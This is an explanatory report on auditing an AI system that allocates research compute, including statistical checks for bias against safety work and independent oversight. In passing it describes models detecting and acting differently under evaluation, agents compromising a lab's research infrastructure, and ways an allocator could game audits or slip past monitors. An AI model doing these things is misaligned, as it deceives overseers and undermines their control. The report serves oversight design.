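Auditing a sample of rejected proposals will still undervalue directions that start slowly and safety work whose benefits the metric doesn't record. It will also usually miss very rare successes. If one rejected proposal in 1,000 would lead to a breakthrough, auditing 20 a month for a year gives only a 21 percent chance of including such a proposal. The agents that run the tests shouldn't know which proposals the allocator rejected, or they may put less effort into those.

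### Testing a new allocator on old decisions

The lab can also use its records to judge a new allocator before giving it any compute. This is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one decision rule would have done from results collected under another. Its basic formula comes from a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published for surveys in 1952:

estimated useful results = Σ π*ᵢ* *A*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ

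Here *e*ᵢ is the probability that the lab would run proposal *i* under the old system, including any chance of an audit. *A*ᵢ is 1 if the lab ran it and 0 if it didn't, *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the result was useful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the new allocator would fund it. A successful proposal that had a 10 percent chance of being run counts ten times, because the lab will have run only about one in ten proposals like it.

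The earlier estimate of 90 missed successes is a simple case of this formula. Each rejected proposal had a 20 in 900 chance of being picked for the audit sample, so each success in the sample counts as 45, and the two found give an estimate of 90.

Suppose a new allocator would also have funded 180 proposals, of which the old one funded 120 and rejected 60. The 120 funded proposals gave 40 useful results, each counted once because the old allocator was certain to fund those proposals. Usually only one or two of the 20 audited rejects will be among the new allocator's 60. If none of those succeeds, the estimate for the new allocator is 40 useful results, and if one does, it is 85. The old allocator produced 54, so a single audited run could determine which allocator looks better.

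After a year of audits, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 8 useful results a month. The lab would learn faster by drawing all 20 audits from the 60 proposals on which the two allocators disagree. Each success would then count only three times, and the standard error would be about 5 after one month.

The formula fails for proposals that had no chance of running. Suppose the new allocator would fund 30 proposals of a kind that the old one always rejected and the lab never audited. They add nothing to the sum, so the estimate counts all 30 as failures, and the lab can't detect this from the final number. Before trusting an estimate, the lab should list every proposal that the new allocator would fund but that had a propensity of zero. A propensity of 1 in 1,000 is hardly better, because one lucky success would count 1,000 times.

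Off-policy evaluation also estimates the value of each decision separately. It leaves out the follow-up work that a newly funded direction would have inspired, which may be the main reason to fund it.

### The same plan under two labels

The lab can test whether the allocator favours one kind of work by submitting the same plan twice and changing only the framing. For example, a study of how a model represents uncertainty could be presented as a way to detect deception or as a way to improve benchmark scores. Other pairs could change the author from a person to an agent, or the wording from hedged to confident. These tests take little compute because the lab doesn't have to run the proposed experiments.

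Suppose the lab submits 200 plans, each in a safety version and a capabilities version.

| | Safety version funded | Safety version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities version funded** | 10 | 22 |
| **Capabilities version rejected** | 8 | 160 |

Only the 30 pairs with split decisions show a preference, and 22 of those favour the capabilities version. If the framing made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, and 22 or more would favour capabilities only about 1 percent of the time. The effect is also large, with the allocator funding 16 percent of the plans when they were about capabilities and 9 percent when they were about safety.

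A milder preference is easy to miss. If the allocator favoured capabilities in 60 percent of split decisions, a test with 30 splits would detect the preference less than one time in five at the usual 5 percent significance level. If a lab tries many kinds of framing, about one in 20 will seem to matter by chance, so it should decide in advance which comparisons it cares about.

The allocator might also detect that it is being tested. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly detect evaluations and behave differently in them. Sending the two versions weeks apart, among ordinary proposals, would make the test harder to detect.

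An allocator that treats the safety and capabilities versions of a study differently isn't always biased, since a lab may have good reason to value the study more for one purpose than the other. Before looking at the audit results, the lab has to decide whether the framing should matter. Many safety plans also have no natural capabilities version. An allocator that treats both framings equally could still undervalue every study whose results are hard to score.

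### Forecasts and shares by direction

If the allocator forecasts each test's chance of success, the lab can check the forecasts separately for each direction. An allocator is *calibrated* if the tests it gives a 30 percent chance succeed about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The table shows a month in which the allocator looks perfectly calibrated overall.

| Direction | Funded tests | Forecast successes | Actual successes |
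|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 72 | 24 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54 | 18 | 17 |
| Architecture | 27 | 9 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 27 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 180 | 54 | 54 |

Interpretability proposals succeeded more than twice as often as the allocator expected. If the forecasts were right, seven or more would succeed only about 2.5 percent of the time. But the lab is checking four directions, so even with accurate forecasts it should expect a surprise about this large in at least one of them in about one month out of ten. This result is a good reason to audit more interpretability proposals, but not yet enough to conclude that the allocator underrates them.

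The lab can't tell from funded tests whether the allocator is right about the proposals it rejects, so it should also check the allocator's forecasts for the audit sample. Calibration is also a weak measure of skill. An allocator that gave every proposal the same 30 percent chance would be calibrated for this month as a whole but couldn't rank the proposals.

A simple measure of the portfolio's concentration is the effective number of directions, 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of compute. The example lab's original shares of 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent give 3.4. If interpretability's share shrinks to half a percent and the other shares grow in proportion, the number falls to 2.7.

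This number would stay at 3.4 if training data and interpretability swapped shares, so the lab also needs to track each direction separately. It should do the same within safety research, where work with clear benchmarks can displace vaguer work without changing the total. The measure also doesn't detect near-copies within a direction, so an auditor should group proposals by purpose, as He and colleagues did with edits.

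A narrower range of research doesn't by itself prove that the allocator made a mistake. When the number measuring that range falls, the lab should check recent gains on tests whose scores the allocator wasn't trying to raise.

### Metrics the allocator never sees

The lab's private tests stay useful only if they are hidden from the allocator and from the agents whose work it funds. A year after the decisions, reviewers could compare 20 funded proposals with 20 rejected proposals that were audited, without knowing which had been rejected. They might ask whether a later model used the method, whether the gain appeared on the private tests, and whether the result changed a decision about releasing a model.

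The lab should give a full follow-up budget to a few of the rejected research directions it audits, because follow-up experiments would otherwise favour the funded work. The audit will still miss benefits that take longer than a year to appear.

A hidden metric also becomes less reliable as the lab uses it to choose between allocators. Suppose the lab tries 20 equally good versions of an allocator, and their scores on the hidden metric vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best-scoring version will look about 3.7 points better than it is. A lab that picks allocators this way needs another, unused metric to judge the winner.

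The random seed, the number that determines which rejects the computer draws, needs the same protection. An allocator that knew the draw in advance could fund any strong proposals in it, so the audit would find only weak ones. The lab should therefore finalize the allocator's decisions before anyone draws the sample.

The seed and the hidden metrics should belong to someone who doesn't compete for compute or build the allocator, such as an outside auditor or an internal audit team that reports to the board. The auditor could still be tempted to redraw until the results look good. To rule this out, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a long random seed before the allocator decides, then reveal the seed afterwards so that others can repeat the draw.

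The seed and the metrics should be stored on machines that research agents can't reach. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

The lab should also test the audit. One of Chan and colleagues' metrics is the share of sabotage attempts that a lab's oversight catches when the lab instructs an AI system to subvert research. To apply this to allocation, a lab could secretly lower the allocator's scores for one research direction and record which checks detect the change and how soon. This would measure how well the audit detects neglect, but not how likely a real allocator is to neglect a direction.

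### Can anyone explain the decision?

All these checks examine the allocator's choices, but a person usually approves those choices. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it. An auditor picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they must explain the design, the process and the findings without help from an AI system, as in an oral examination for a thesis.

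At least one person on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands. If the team fails, the lab pauses any release that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the lab can suspend a whole unit's authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

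Auditors choose some contributions for their importance and others at random. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

No one has tried the method at a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take two auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab's staff about 150, not counting initial training and setting up access.

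There are also signs that human review is getting thinner. In open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36 percent of their early 2024 rate for code with traceable AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. The drop is partly because regular contributors were submitting far more code. Frontier labs may differ, but a research director who approves hundreds of an allocator's choices faces the same pressure.

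To audit allocation this way, the lab would have to count its funding decisions as contributions, because an auditor who looks only at completed work will never ask about a proposal that the lab didn't run. Bodkin and colleagues' definition covers work that changes an organisation's products or beliefs, so a decision to end a direction could qualify. They also want auditors to be able to see how research compute is allocated. However, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures, so a director who can explain exactly why interpretability lost its compute will pass even if the decision was wrong.

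### Is safety research keeping pace?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have automated AI research, and several could show whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research. A lab could compare AI systems' performance on the two kinds of research task, or ask safety and pretraining teams how much AI speeds up their work.

Even if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally, safety could still fall behind. Suppose AI triples what each GPU-hour produces in both kinds of research, while safety's share of compute falls from 15 percent to 5. Safety output doesn't change, while capabilities output more than triples. The lab would see this only if it also tracked compute shares. Chan and colleagues propose a metric for how compute is distributed, but its categories are stages of development, such as pretraining, evaluation and experiments,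 so the lab would need to add research directions.

Another of their metrics is a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, including how to divide compute among teams. It asks whether an AI system generated the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. This could reveal influence that OpenAI's figures on planning text don't measure.

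Surveys are weak evidence on their own. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. For allocation, the lab can check survey answers against its log by counting how often people changed the allocator's list. If it runs some of the proposals that people removed, it can also compare their results with those of the proposals people added.

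### What outsiders can see

Anthropic publishes measures of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. The oversight figures concern dangerous actions. According to IT之家, one monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. An allocator that repeatedly rejected good interpretability proposals would probably not trigger either monitor, because no single rejection is dangerous.

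OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of agents, and reported that by mid-August agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. It has also published changes in GPU use for some reinforcement-learning work. Neither company seems to have published what happened to rejected proposals. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither had proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits.

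Outsiders can estimate some totals without a lab's help. In Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a spending total doesn't show how much compute any research direction received.

Access to internal records helps more. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, saw data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to check the company's conclusions. It agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning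 threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore disagree with a lab in public, even when the lab can redact the evidence.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as its compute figures. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Evaluators with that access could compare published shares with the records of what ran on the GPUs, repeat the audit draw from the revealed seed, and rerun the allocator on old proposals to check its propensities. They would still have to read some of the work to tell whether a project labelled "safety" deserves the label. An auditor who relies on a lab for income or continued access also has a reason to go easy on it. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits, in which the lab doesn't choose its auditor, a strong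 safeguard.

### What the law requires

No law seems to require an AI lab to disclose how it divides compute among research directions. Chan and colleagues describe two similar duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used for pretraining. New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

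The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's published summary doesn't mention how labs divide their compute. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

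A proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a rule might reveal that an AI system was allocating compute, but not which research directions had lost it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of compute distribution, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, because detailed figures could help competitors. But totals could hide a lab that neglects safety. If five labs of equal size use an average of 6 percent of their compute for safety, each might use 6 percent, or one might use 22 percent and the other four only 2 percent.
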